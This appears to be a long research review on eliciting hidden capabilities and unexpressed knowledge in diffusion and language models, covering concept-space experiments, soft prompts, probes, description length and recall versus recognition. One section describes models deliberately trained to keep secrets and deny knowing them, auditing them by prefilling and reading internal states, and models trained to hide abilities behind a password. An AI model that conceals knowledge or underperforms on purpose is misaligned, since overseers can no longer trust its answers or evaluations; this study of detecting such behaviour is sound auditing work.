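In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion models to draw circles. Each training picture was 32 by 32 pixels and contained one circle, which was red or blue and large or small. The researchers treat such pictures as points in a concept space, where each axis is a property that can vary independently of the others. With colour on one axis and size on the other, the four kinds of circle are the corners of a square. The training data had 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles, but no small blue ones. To draw a small blue circle, a model had to combine a colour and a size that never occurred together in its training.

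Each prompt consisted of four numbers, three for the amounts of red, green and blue and one for the size. The researchers saved copies of each model at many points in training, asked each copy in three ways for a small blue circle, and had a classifier check the results.

A plain prompt used the ordinary values for blue and small. An exaggerated prompt asked for a stronger blue than usual, for instance by changing the red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). The remaining method kept the plain prompt but changed the internal state $h$ that the model computed from it:

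$$h' = h + \alpha\,h_{\text{blue}} - \beta\,h_{\text{large}}$$

Here $h_{\text{blue}}$ and $h_{\text{large}}$ are the parts of $h$ that lie in the directions for blue and large, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much of each to add or remove.

Early in training, all three methods failed, and the models drew something close to one of the circles they had trained on. If size differed more sharply than colour in the training pictures, for example, they got the size right first and the colour wrong. After about 6,000 training steps, the exaggerated prompt and the change to internal states both began to produce small blue circles in all five runs. The plain prompt reached almost 100 per cent accuracy in some runs after about 8,000 steps and failed in the others. A tester who used only plain prompts at 7,000 steps would have wrongly concluded that none of the five models could draw a small blue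 circle.

The same exaggerated prompt did not work on copies of the model from before step 6,000, so the prompt can't have supplied the ability by itself. Strengthening guidance, the setting that ties pictures more closely to the prompt, also helped only after that point.

Both methods rely on exaggerated prompts, since the researchers found the direction for blue by feeding the model an exaggerated blue prompt. This makes it slightly less impressive that the two methods began to work at the same time. The researchers also tried several strengths of each method, and for the exaggerated prompts they reported the best of five. This selection would have raised the scores of the early copies too, but those still failed.

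To find out why plain prompts lagged behind, Park and colleagues looked at the embedding module, which converts the prompt's numbers into a form the rest of the network can use. They took this module from the fully trained model and put it into copies from earlier in training. In some runs, plain prompts then worked at about the same stage of training as the other two methods. In those runs, the rest of the network could already draw small blue circles, but the original module didn't yet convert the prompt well enough. In other runs, the transplant didn't help. Park and colleagues say that it works when the finished model can handle plain prompts. This makes sense because a module that never learned to convert the prompt can't fix an earlier copy.

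Incomplete captions made the problem worse. In another experiment the missing combination was a blue triangle, and the researchers removed the colour from half of the prompts for red triangles. Exaggerated prompts for a blue triangle reached 100 per cent accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while plain prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. When the researchers removed the colour from all the red-triangle prompts, the models learned to draw every triangle red. The researchers compare this to an image generator that draws a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one. People rarely mention that a strawberry is red, so training does little to separate the colour from the fruit.

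Park and colleagues also trained a model on more realistic images than circles and triangles, using photographs of celebrities that included men with and without hats but only bareheaded women. Changing the model's internal states began to produce women in hats after about 500,000 training steps, while plain prompts still failed after two million. In a small demonstration, exaggerated prompts also helped Stable Diffusion v1.4 produce unusual combinations. This supports the idea that larger models have abilities that plain prompts do not reveal. It is little evidence for the researchers' broader hypothesis that generative models acquire such abilities suddenly, because they did not follow Stable Diffusion through its training.

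*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a later paper, found something similar by comparing language models before and after further training on a task. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement that came from training all of the model's parameters. That few parameters can hardly contain a method for answering science questions or solving equations, so the models must already have had most of what they needed.

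The exaggerated prompt would be easy to add to Gwern's test. If Nano Banana Pro makes a dull picture from an accurate description of the futurist painting, the tester can ask for colours far more brilliant than the original's. If the new picture's colours match the original's, the model could already produce them and had responded too weakly to the description.

### Secrets that researchers planted

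Language models can also have information that they use but don't state. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to keep a secret. One kind gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another gives advice that suits a user of a particular gender but denies knowing the user's gender. Both are versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B, and they had to infer the secret from examples of hints or advice because their training data never stated it. The third kind, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, follows an instruction that appears in the prompt in encoded form but won't reveal it.

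A failure to extract a secret is uninformative if the model never learned it. The researchers therefore gave each model a task that it could do well only by using the secret. They asked the first kind of model to give hints about a word of its choice, and checked whether it chose the secret one. They asked the second kind questions with two possible answers, where the right one depended on the user's gender, and gave the third kind new encoded instructions to follow. The trained models did far better than the originals, and about as well as the originals did when the researchers put the secret in the prompt. This showed that the trained models had learned the secrets and could use them.

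A smaller language model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret using various methods. Some methods used only text, while others read the internal states of the model with the secret or added random noise to them.

The best text methods involved prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's output, as GPT-3's users did. When the auditor started with a direct question about the secret, prefilling raised its success rate above 90 per cent for both the user's gender and the encoded instruction. The gender result is less impressive because there were only two possible answers, so an auditor with no information would be right half the time. If the auditor guesses whenever a method reveals nothing, a 90 per cent success rate means the method revealed the answer in about 80 per cent of cases. The encoded instruction was much harder to guess, although the auditor had five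 attempts and a judge scored the closest one.

Almost no method worked well for the secret word when the question was direct. Cywiński and colleagues think this is because training had strongly suppressed that specific English word. Combining methods helped noticeably, so even if every method had failed on its own, that result would have been misleading.

Reading internal states usually helped the auditor, but less than prefilling did. Adding noise and raising the temperature did little. Reading internal states worked better on ordinary requests than on direct questions about the secret. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, in which case its internal states may not contain it. Searching internal states for knowledge therefore requires a prompt that makes the model use it.

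The researchers also read the internal states of the original models, before the secrets were trained into them. These readings did not help the auditor and sometimes misled it, so the improvement on the trained models came from their secrets rather than from the extra text. The encoded instructions were a partial exception, because the original Llama could already decode some of them.

An earlier draft of the study reported much better results from methods that read the secret-word models' internal states. The training data contained little besides the secret-word game, which biased those states towards the secret even when the models were doing something else. Cywiński and colleagues then mixed in at least ten times as much unrelated conversation, and the unrealistic advantage disappeared. Knowledge that researchers plant in a single round of training may still be easier to find than knowledge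 a model picks up over months from billions of pages.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) introduces new verbalizers, which put another model's internal states into words. On the same secret-keeping models, they outperformed all earlier methods of reading internal states and at least matched the best text methods on two of the three kinds of secret. The earlier poor results from reading internal states were therefore partly due to the tools. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) applies such methods to censored models, whose secrets the researchers did not have to plant.

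### How far away an ability is

The experiments so far test whether a method brings out an ability. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, tries to measure how much it takes to bring one out. A language model first converts each token of a prompt into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Ordinary prompts can use only the embeddings of tokens in the vocabulary, but a soft prompt consists of extra embeddings that can contain any numbers. To find useful ones, a program inserts them into the model's input, measures the model's error on examples of the task, and adjusts the embeddings to reduce that error. It repeats this many times without changing the model.

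Nordby defines the distance from a model $M$ to an ability as the smallest number of these embeddings that brings the error down to some threshold $T$:

$$C(M,D,T) = \min\{\,n : L(M,D,n) \le T\,\}$$

Here $D$ is the set of examples and $L$ is the error with $n$ embeddings. If one embedding is enough, the ability is close to the model's default behaviour, and if it takes hundreds, the ability is far from it. If no number is enough, the model may not have the ability, at least not in a form that any prompt can reach. When there is no natural threshold, Nordby looks for the point at which more embeddings stop helping.

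The table gives results for Pythia 410M, a small open model with 410 million parameters. The error is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct token. An error of 0.16 corresponds to a typical probability of 85 per cent, and an error of 7.1 to a probability of less than 0.1 per cent.

| Task | No soft prompt | 1 embedding | 16 embeddings | 64 embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
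| Repeat one token for ever | 19.8 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat a nine-token phrase for ever | 15.5 | 2.82 | 0.56 | 0.002 |
| Find a path across a small grid | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Predict the token eight places ahead | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
| Predict ordinary text | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Repeating the phrase "the great and terrible meowster jones" is further from what the model does without a soft prompt than repeating a single token, which is very close to it. With a soft prompt of one embedding, the model produced a jumble of pieces of the phrase, and with 64 embeddings it repeated the phrase perfectly. Predicting ordinary text is a useful check because Pythia was trained only on that task, so there should be no hidden ability to reveal, and the soft prompts didn't improve its predictions.

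A falling error can wrongly suggest that a model has a hard-to-reach ability, as an experiment with chess shows. Nordby gave two smaller Pythia models up to 1,024 embeddings to help them predict the moves in online games. The larger model's error fell from 2.40 to 1.66 with one embedding and to 0.91 with 1,024, but even then it struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that the model had no significant ability to play chess, and that the prompt gradually combined parts of the model's other mechanisms to imitate surface features such as chess notation.

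Nordby also used soft prompts to undo later training. TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, has a base version and a chat version, and the chat version was slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text. Giving each version a soft prompt of 64 embeddings shrank the gap by almost two-thirds, though the chat version kept some of its chat-trained behavior. A suitable input could therefore still recover much of what chat training had changed.

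These distances are upper limits, since a better search might find a shorter prompt. Nordby had little computing power and stopped most of the searches early. With 16 embeddings, Pythia 410M did worse at repeating a five-token phrase than a nine-token one, probably due more to the unstable search than to the phrases. On the grid task, 64 embeddings did slightly worse than 16, although a longer prompt could in principle do everything a shorter one does. A large distance can thus mean that the ability needs a long prompt or that the search was poor, so only a small distance is easy to interpret.

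### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Even a small distance may not show that the model already had the ability. A soft prompt is fitted to examples of the task, so the search may have put the answers into the prompt. The prompt has considerable room for them. Each embedding for the smallest Pythia model contains 512 numbers, so 1,024 embeddings contain more than half a million, all chosen to suit chess games. Nordby prefers soft prompts to further training because changing a model's weights may add abilities it didn't have. But a soft prompt may also add information the model lacked, even though the weights stay fixed.

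Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, measured how serious the problem is by testing BERT on statements with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___". Handwritten prompts recovered 31 per cent of the facts. Soft prompts, found by a search that used a separate set of facts about other people and things, recovered 51 per cent. The same search got 20 per cent right on a copy of BERT with random weights, which had never processed any text, so the higher score with soft prompts doesn't by itself show that BERT knew more than the handwritten prompts had revealed.

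The untrained network could not have contained any information about Dante. Its score came from patterns in the facts used in the search. For example, Antarctica was the correct answer to 72 per cent of the continent questions in the test set, so a prompt that makes the model output "Antarctica" every time will score 72 per cent on them. Names can also contain the answer, as in a question about the maker of the BMW E9.

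Subtracting 20 from 51 would not give the share of facts that BERT knew. Some facts are both easy to guess and known to the model, so the subtraction removes too much. But a trained network may also be better than a random one at exploiting patterns, and then the subtraction removes too little. Zhong and colleagues found evidence of this second problem using another method, which searches for prompts made of ordinary tokens. It got nothing right on the random network, but on the real BERT it found prompts that produced the most common answer more than 95 per cent of the time for six types of fact. A tester who relied only on the random network would have concluded that this method couldn't teach the model anything.

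For a better comparison, Zhong and colleagues left out facts that are easy to guess. They trained three simple models on the same separate set of facts and removed every test item that any of the models got right. On the remaining items, BERT scored 24 per cent with handwritten prompts and 33 per cent with soft prompts. This nine-point gain is much better evidence of knowledge that the handwritten prompts missed, though the researchers caution that other patterns might still explain some of it.

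The same controls would work for the soup. Suppose a tester optimises a soft prompt until a model writes a correct recipe for chłodnik. The tester could then invent a soup and optimise a prompt of the same length until the model writes that recipe. If this is just as easy, the prompt can store a recipe, and the success with chłodnik doesn't show that its recipe was already in the model. The tester could also optimise a prompt on other Polish soups and check whether the model then writes a correct recipe for chłodnik. This prompt couldn't store the chłodnik recipe, but the model might still guess some ingredients because many Polish soups contain soured cream. To measure this guessing, the tester would need to run the same test on a model that writes well but wasn't trained on any text about chłodnik.

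A model that lacks only the ability in question is a better control than a random network, because it still has all the general skills that a prompt could exploit. The early copies of Park's models and the original versions of Cywiński's are close to this kind of control. Outsiders rarely have a comparable model for a commercial chatbot.

When further training brings out an ability, it can be hard to tell whether the model already had it. For *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to hide abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then compared ways to bring the abilities out without it. Further training worked best. The researchers could say that it revealed the abilities because the models had already shown them when given the password. Ordinary models have no password, so researchers can't make the same check. *On Distinguishing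 Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that training on good enough examples may teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself.

### Counting the information that training adds

If no suitable control model exists, the speed of learning may help. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much useful information a model has to absorb as it improves. Their measure, the excess description length (EDL), is

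$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's error on training example $i$ just before it learns from that example, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average error on new examples. If the logarithms are base 2, the result is in bits.

Suppose two models each train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with an error of 1 bit per question, and finish with an error of 0.1 bits, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 93 per cent. One model reaches that final error after ten questions, so its EDL is 10 × 0.9, or 9 bits. The other improves evenly over all 1,000 questions, so its average excess over the final error is 0.45 bits and its EDL is 450 bits. The two models have the same score as each other both before and after training, but the first probably needed only to find out what the tester wanted,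 while the second had to learn something.

If the tester assigns "yes" and "no" at random, no model could predict the answers. Each one takes about 1 bit to encode before the model has trained on it, and new answers still take about 1 bit after training. The EDL is therefore close to zero, even if the model has memorised all 1,000 answers through repeated training. A low EDL suggests a hidden ability only when the model has also become good at new examples.

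*Bits That Count* applies the measure to real language models on tasks such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. When a model already had the relevant knowledge, a single example sometimes brought out a large part of its best performance. Bringing a model without that knowledge to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. The researchers also varied what models knew beforehand and found that prior knowledge caused the difference.

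EDL depends on the training method as well as the model. A method that learns slowly will produce a large EDL even for an ability the model already had, so testers can compare results only when they use the same method. EDL can also be small when the model lacked something that takes little information to supply. Suppose a model can shift letters along the alphabet by any number of places, and a tester wants a shift of seven. One example, in which COLD becomes JVSK, picks out the right shift from 25 possibilities, which takes about 4.6 bits, and the model can then encode any word. The example taught the model which shift the tester wanted and revealed that it could already shift letters, but the 4.6 bits don't determine whether "the ability" means knowing the shift or being able to shift letters.

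## Correct answers that never appear in a thousand samples

Cywiński and colleagues could check that their models had learned the secrets because they had planted them. Researchers can't check this way whether a model has learned an ordinary fact from its training data. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, nevertheless argue that language models know many facts they don't express. In extreme cases, all 1,000 answers sampled from a model were wrong, although a probe on its internal states ranked the true answer above all of them. Later studies dispute how much of this knowledge is missing from the output, and have found other ways to bring it out.

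### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Because a single answer is weak evidence either way, Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge over many possible answers at once. They give every answer a score and count how often a correct answer outscores an incorrect one:

$$K(q;S)=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $S$ is the scoring method, and $\Omega$ is the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and an incorrect answer $\tilde a$. The term in the sum is 1 if the correct answer scores higher and 0 if it doesn't. $K$ is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for random scores.

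An external scoring method may use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, while an internal method may also use the model's internal states. The researchers say a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every external method.

Two of the three external methods use the probability that the model would write the answer, one with a correction for length and one without. The third, called P(True), shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability of a yes. The internal method is a probe that uses the model's internal state after the question and a proposed answer to estimate the chance that the answer is correct.

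One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives the scores for Gemma 2 9B.

| Proposed answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
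| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **$K$** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

In 1,000 samples, Gemma wrote "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses", which is also correct. Pairing each of these answers with each of four incorrect ones makes eight pairs, and $K$ is the fraction in which the correct answer scores higher. When the score is Gemma's probability of writing the answer, "Volvo" scores above three of the wrong answers and below "BMW", while "Volvo Buses" scores above none, so $K$ is 3/8. P(True) does better but gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, and a tie doesn't count as correct. Only the probe gets all eight pairs right.

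$K$ depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfect $K$ can rest on small differences between them. The probe gave "Volvo" an 8 per cent chance of being correct and "BMW Group" 6.5 per cent. Even "Volvo Buses" scored below 50 per cent, so if that had been the cut-off for accepting each answer, all six would have been rejected.

### A thousand samples for each question

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions of four kinds: whom someone is married to, which company makes a product, who wrote a book, and which label represents a musician. Each has one clear answer that is hard to guess. Each model answered every question once at temperature 0 and 1,000 times at temperature 1, and another language model compared the answers with those in Wikidata, a public database. For 64 per cent of the questions, the samples did not include the Wikidata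 answer, so the researchers added it to the sampled answers.

They trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly at temperature 0. For each question, the probe received the correct answer and a wrong one that the model had produced at temperature 2. If they had mixed questions the model could answer with questions it couldn't, the probe might have learned to detect familiar topics, which would not help it choose between two answers to the same question.

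The probe gave a higher $K$ than any external method for every model and every kind of question. The average relative gap was 40 per cent, equivalent to $K$ rising from 0.50 to 0.70. It was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama. Llama's gap was small because P(True), the best external method throughout, worked especially well on it.

All 1,000 samples were wrong for 56 per cent of the questions. For 9 per cent of all questions, the model never produced the true answer, but when the researchers added it to the sampled answers, the probe ranked it above every wrong one. The figure was 7.2 per cent when they counted only the questions where the model's calculated probability of giving the true answer was also below 1 per cent. Luck can explain only a few of these cases. The researchers' counts suggest that a model produced over 200 different answers to a typical question about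 a spouse, and a random ranking would put the true answer above 200 wrong ones only about once in 200 questions.

The researchers also had the probe choose one answer from each set of 1,000 samples. This raised accuracy from 21.2 per cent at temperature 0 to 23.7 per cent, a relative gain of 12 per cent. When they added the correct answer to the sets that lacked it, accuracy rose to 32.0 per cent. This additional gain, about 40 per cent of the original accuracy, is not available in practice because the probe can't choose an answer that isn't in the samples.

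At least one sample was correct for about 44 per cent of the questions, but the probe chose a correct answer for only 24 per cent. It therefore passed over a correct sample for about 20 per cent of the questions, compared with only about 8 per cent that it lost to missing answers. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the models may have guessed the passed-over answers without knowing them. That is plausible for an answer that appears once or twice in 1,000 samples, but it also means that the models' main problem was not a failure to produce answers they knew.

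Gemma had the largest gap in $K$, but its accuracy rose by only 4 per cent when the probe chose its answers, compared with 15 per cent for Llama. $K$ improves whenever a correct answer moves above a wrong one, but accuracy improves only when a correct answer moves into first place.

### Recognising an answer and recalling it

The probe evaluates an answer supplied to it, which is recognition. Producing the answer from the question alone is recall, which people are often worse at. Someone who can't name the capital of Burkina Faso may still pick Ouagadougou from a list.

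Supplying the answer changes the model's internal state. Once the text includes "Volvo Buses", the model can combine whatever it learned about that company with the name B58. The probe's success shows that the resulting state differs from the state after a wrong answer, but it doesn't show that "Volvo Buses" was anywhere in the internal state when the model began its reply.

In Harding and Sharadin's terms, these models have an ability to recognise some facts but have not shown an ability to recall them. If 1,000 samples contain no correct answer, its probability is below about 0.3 per cent, but only for the prompt used. The researchers used one wording of each question and told the models to reply with just a name. They say a carefully written instruction might have done significantly better.

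### What the probe may have added

Gekhman and colleagues kept the test facts out of the probe's training, so the probe can't have stored them. But it may have learned what a correct answer usually looks like. The correct answers in its training all matched Wikidata's wording exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at temperature 2, which often produces odd names. The true answers the researchers added to the test also had Wikidata's wording, so some may have ranked highly because they looked like proper entries. A tester could check this by adding a wrong name from Wikidata that the model had never produced and counting how often the probe ranks it first.

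In the probe's training data, the correct answers were also the ones the model was most likely to give. If the probe had learned to favour likely answers, it would have ranked correct answers that never appeared in the samples too low, making the finding harder to obtain.

Probes have a further advantage because training teaches them exactly what the researchers want. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this advantage can be, although it studied requests to an AI assistant and not facts. The researchers labelled each request by whether it needed outside information, whether it needed calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something, such as a booking. Probes trained on Llama 3.1 8B's internal states for 1,600 requests got all three labels right for 94 per cent of 920 new ones. Llama itself got 68 per cent right when it was given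 the definitions and four examples and asked for the labels.

But simple classifiers trained on the text of the same 1,600 requests, without Llama's internal states, scored 83 to 86 per cent. Training on labelled examples could therefore account for about 18 of the 26 percentage points separating the probes' accuracy from that of Llama's own answers. Some labels follow conventions that have to be learned from examples. For example, "Find a hotel" is labelled as changing nothing, even if the user intends to book.

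The probes still did better than the text classifiers, especially on 220 requests with misleading wording. One of these requests mentioned a report called "Current Stock" but already contained the figure it asked for. The probes on Llama got all three labels right for 60 per cent of these requests, compared with 39 per cent for the best text classifier. Llama's internal states therefore contained useful information that the simpler classifiers could not get from the text. Choo and colleagues note that their comparison doesn't rule out Llama giving the right labels under another prompt.

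A probe can also be more accurate than a model overall and still be wrong on questions that the model gets right. The talk *Cognitive Dissonance* discusses a typical case in which a model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly and a probe gets 75 per cent. The same figures would result if only the probe were right on 15 per cent of questions and only the model on 10 per cent. They therefore don't show that the model knows the truth in another 5 per cent of cases and outputs something false. Choo and colleagues counted the individual cases for Llama and found that only the probe was right on 30 per cent of requests, and only the stated answer on 4 per cent.

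### Giving the output a fair chance

A stricter test adds the internal states to a detector that already uses all the information in the output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) did this for one Qwen and one Llama model, scoring the detectors by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On multiple-choice questions, internal states raised the score by 0.03 for Qwen and 0.06 for Llama. On questions about whether an identifier exists in a database, the gains were below 0.005, but the output alone already gave a nearly perfect score there.

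*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found that, on average across 14 models, 60 per cent of what probes detected disappeared after controlling for the confidence of the output. Most of what a probe detects may therefore be available from the output, but methods that used only the output could not recover the rest.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect internal states to add little. The model itself computes whether to refuse a question, so its internal states must reflect that decision. Whether an answer is correct also depends on facts about the world, which the model may not represent. In the small models tested, internal states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over simple features of the prompt, which was within the noise. These studies test whether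 internal states predict that a given answer is right, though, while $K$ compares many answers to the same question, so their small gains don't directly contradict *Inside-Out*.

The case for hidden knowledge is stronger for economic statistics. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model trained on a language model's internal states and a few dozen labelled examples often estimated these statistics better than the language model's text did, especially the less common ones. After training on other statistics, it could also be more accurate than the text on a statistic for which it had no labels, so the labels can't have supplied those answers directly. But economic statistics are often related, so an internal state that reflects a region's wealth might give a decent estimate of its unemployment rate without any record of the actual figure.

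### Two versions of one experiment

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, answer "Mostly Not". They take 50 questions, average the internal states for the correct answers, and subtract the average for the wrong ones. The further a new answer's internal state lies along the resulting direction, the more likely the answer is to be correct. This simple method did as well as a trained probe.

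*Correctness Is a Direction*, another version of the work, uses the same method but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. With Qwen-2.5-7B, choosing answers by the direction got 80 per cent of a set of science questions right, compared with 48 per cent for the model's output.

The versions give different results mainly because they score the output differently. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) explains the two usual ways to score multiple-choice questions. In cloze scoring, software adds each option to the question separately and calculates its probability, so the model never sees the options together. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists all the options as A, B, C, etc., and the most probable letter counts as the model's answer. Cloze scoring can penalise a correct option merely because its wording is unusual.

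*Correctness Is a Direction* compared the direction with cloze scoring in five models. The sceptical version covers 12 models on three tests of knowledge and adds lettered scoring. Across the 36 combinations of model and test, the direction beat cloze scoring in 34 but lost to the best lettered method in all 36, by 3.4 to 26 percentage points. Most of the knowledge that seemed hidden was therefore available from the output once the prompt listed the options.

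The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On this test, the direction was more accurate than the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41 points, but not in Qwen2.5-14B. A direction calculated from the answers without the questions was 96 per cent as accurate. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the direction mostly detects whether the answer is a true statement, which the outputs of larger models also come to reflect.

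Their result exposes a weakness in *Inside-Out*. By definition, knowledge is hidden only if no external method can reveal it, but Gekhman and colleagues tried only three, none of which shows the model two candidate answers side by side. A tester could pair the true answer with each wrong one and ask the model which is correct. If its replies ranked the answers as well as the probe did, the knowledge would not count as hidden, although the model would still be recognizing the answer.

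Small details of an external method can affect the result. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examined a software library's default version of P(True), which reads the probability of the word "True" at a point where the model is often about to write something else, such as the letter of an answer. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, its scores on exam questions were no better than chance. Gekhman and colleagues probably avoided this fault, because they asked for the letter A or B and compared the probabilities of those two letters. But someone who relied on the faulty version could easily have reported much hidden knowledge.

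### How a familiar wrong answer can win

If a model can recognise an answer, something must explain why it so rarely writes it. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) proposes an explanation based on the last step of the calculation, in which the model compares its final internal state $h$ with a list of numbers $u_a$ for each token $a$. The token's score is the product of the two, which splits into two parts:

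$$z_a = u_a\cdot\bar h + u_a\cdot(h-\bar h)$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average final state over many questions of the same kind, so the first part is a baseline that the token gets whatever the question, and the second part comes from the particular question. A token's frequency affects its baseline.

Suppose a common wrong name has a baseline of 9 and gets 1 point from the question, while the rare correct name has a baseline of 0 and gets 3. The question adds two more points to the correct name than to the wrong one, but the wrong name still has the higher total, 10 to 3. At temperature 1, the model is then about 1,100 times as likely to write the wrong name, so 1,000 samples could easily miss the correct one. A probe could ignore the baseline and use only the points from the question.

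This would explain how a model's internal state can contain evidence for one answer while the model gives another. The explanation applies most directly when the evidence is present before the model writes the answer, but the probe in *Inside-Out* didn't test whether it was.

### Empty shelves and lost keys

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) look for unexpressed knowledge without using models' internal states, so they could also test commercial models. They distinguish facts that a model never stored (empty shelves) from facts that it stored but can't recall (lost keys). They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

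The test for whether a model has stored a fact starts by giving it the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. The model then has to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. One of the facts tested is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A fact counts as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers are correct on at least one of the two tasks.

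A fact counts as known only if the model can answer four questions about it without the passage. Two ask for the fact in the order of the original text, such as where Oasis first played, and two ask in reverse, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk. The model again has to be right more than half the time, on all four questions. The researchers ask the questions both with and without thinking, where thinking means that the model writes out intermediate text before it answers.

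The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent of the facts without thinking, and 11 to 12 per cent even with thinking. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85 per cent in the smallest model to 23 per cent in the largest, while failures to recall became more common.

The definitions create part of this gap. If a model had an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each task, with or without the passage in the prompt, it would pass at least one of two storage tasks 99 per cent of the time but all four knowledge questions only 66 per cent of the time. It would seem to store but fail to recall about a third of the facts, even though the passage made no difference. Real results are not independent, because a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely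 to pass the next. Even so, the 26 to 34 per cent should not be taken as the share of facts that models cannot recall. A model fails the test even if it answers correctly three times out of eight, whereas the extreme cases in *Inside-Out* had no correct answer in 1,000 samples.

Other comparisons give better evidence that storage and recall differ. GPT-5 recalled 83 per cent of the stored facts when the questions followed the order of the text and 74 per cent when they were reversed. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, none of the 13 models did clearly worse on the reversed ones. The models could therefore use the connection in both directions, at least when the answer was among the options. Gemini-3-Pro also recalled rare facts less often than popular ones, though it had stored nearly all of both. It had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5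 per cent of those from the most visited. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 63 per cent of the rare ones and 85 per cent of the popular ones.

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly, but produced correct answers for at most 20 per cent of the facts that they had not stored. If thinking only gave the models more chances to guess, it should have helped about equally with both groups.

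Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge may consist of facts that models recall in some contexts but not others. If so, an answer that seems accessible only through a model's internal states might appear in its output after a suitable passage. This agrees with the experience of GPT-3's users, although a passage of about 100 words from the original page gives a model far more help than most people could put in a prompt.

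### Writing towards an answer

A model can also supply some of this context itself. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (*Thinking to Recall*, 2026) tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without first writing out their reasoning. Each model has the same weights in both modes, so extra training can't explain an answer that appears only with reasoning. The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of two collections and drew up to 100 answers to each question. They calculated pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k tries.

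Reasoning increased pass@k for every model on both collections, often by more at large k than at k = 1. On one collection, it nearly doubled Qwen's result at large k. Most of the questions needed only a single fact, so there was little to work out. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking made models more consistently correct on the same question. Producing a wider range of guesses could also raise pass@k, but it would not have that effect.

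Part of the improvement came from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this filler raised accuracy on a single try from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on one collection and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on the other. A single "Let me think." helped less, so switching to the reasoning mode can't explain the whole effect. On the first collection, more filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens and then made results worse, and no amount of it matched real reasoning.

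The facts the model recalled while reasoning also helped it answer. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrongly answered Jitari Malla without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. The researchers took the facts from the reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the rest into an ordinary prompt with reasoning switched off. The model again answered correctly. When they replaced the facts with filler of similar length, it wrongly named the seventh king.

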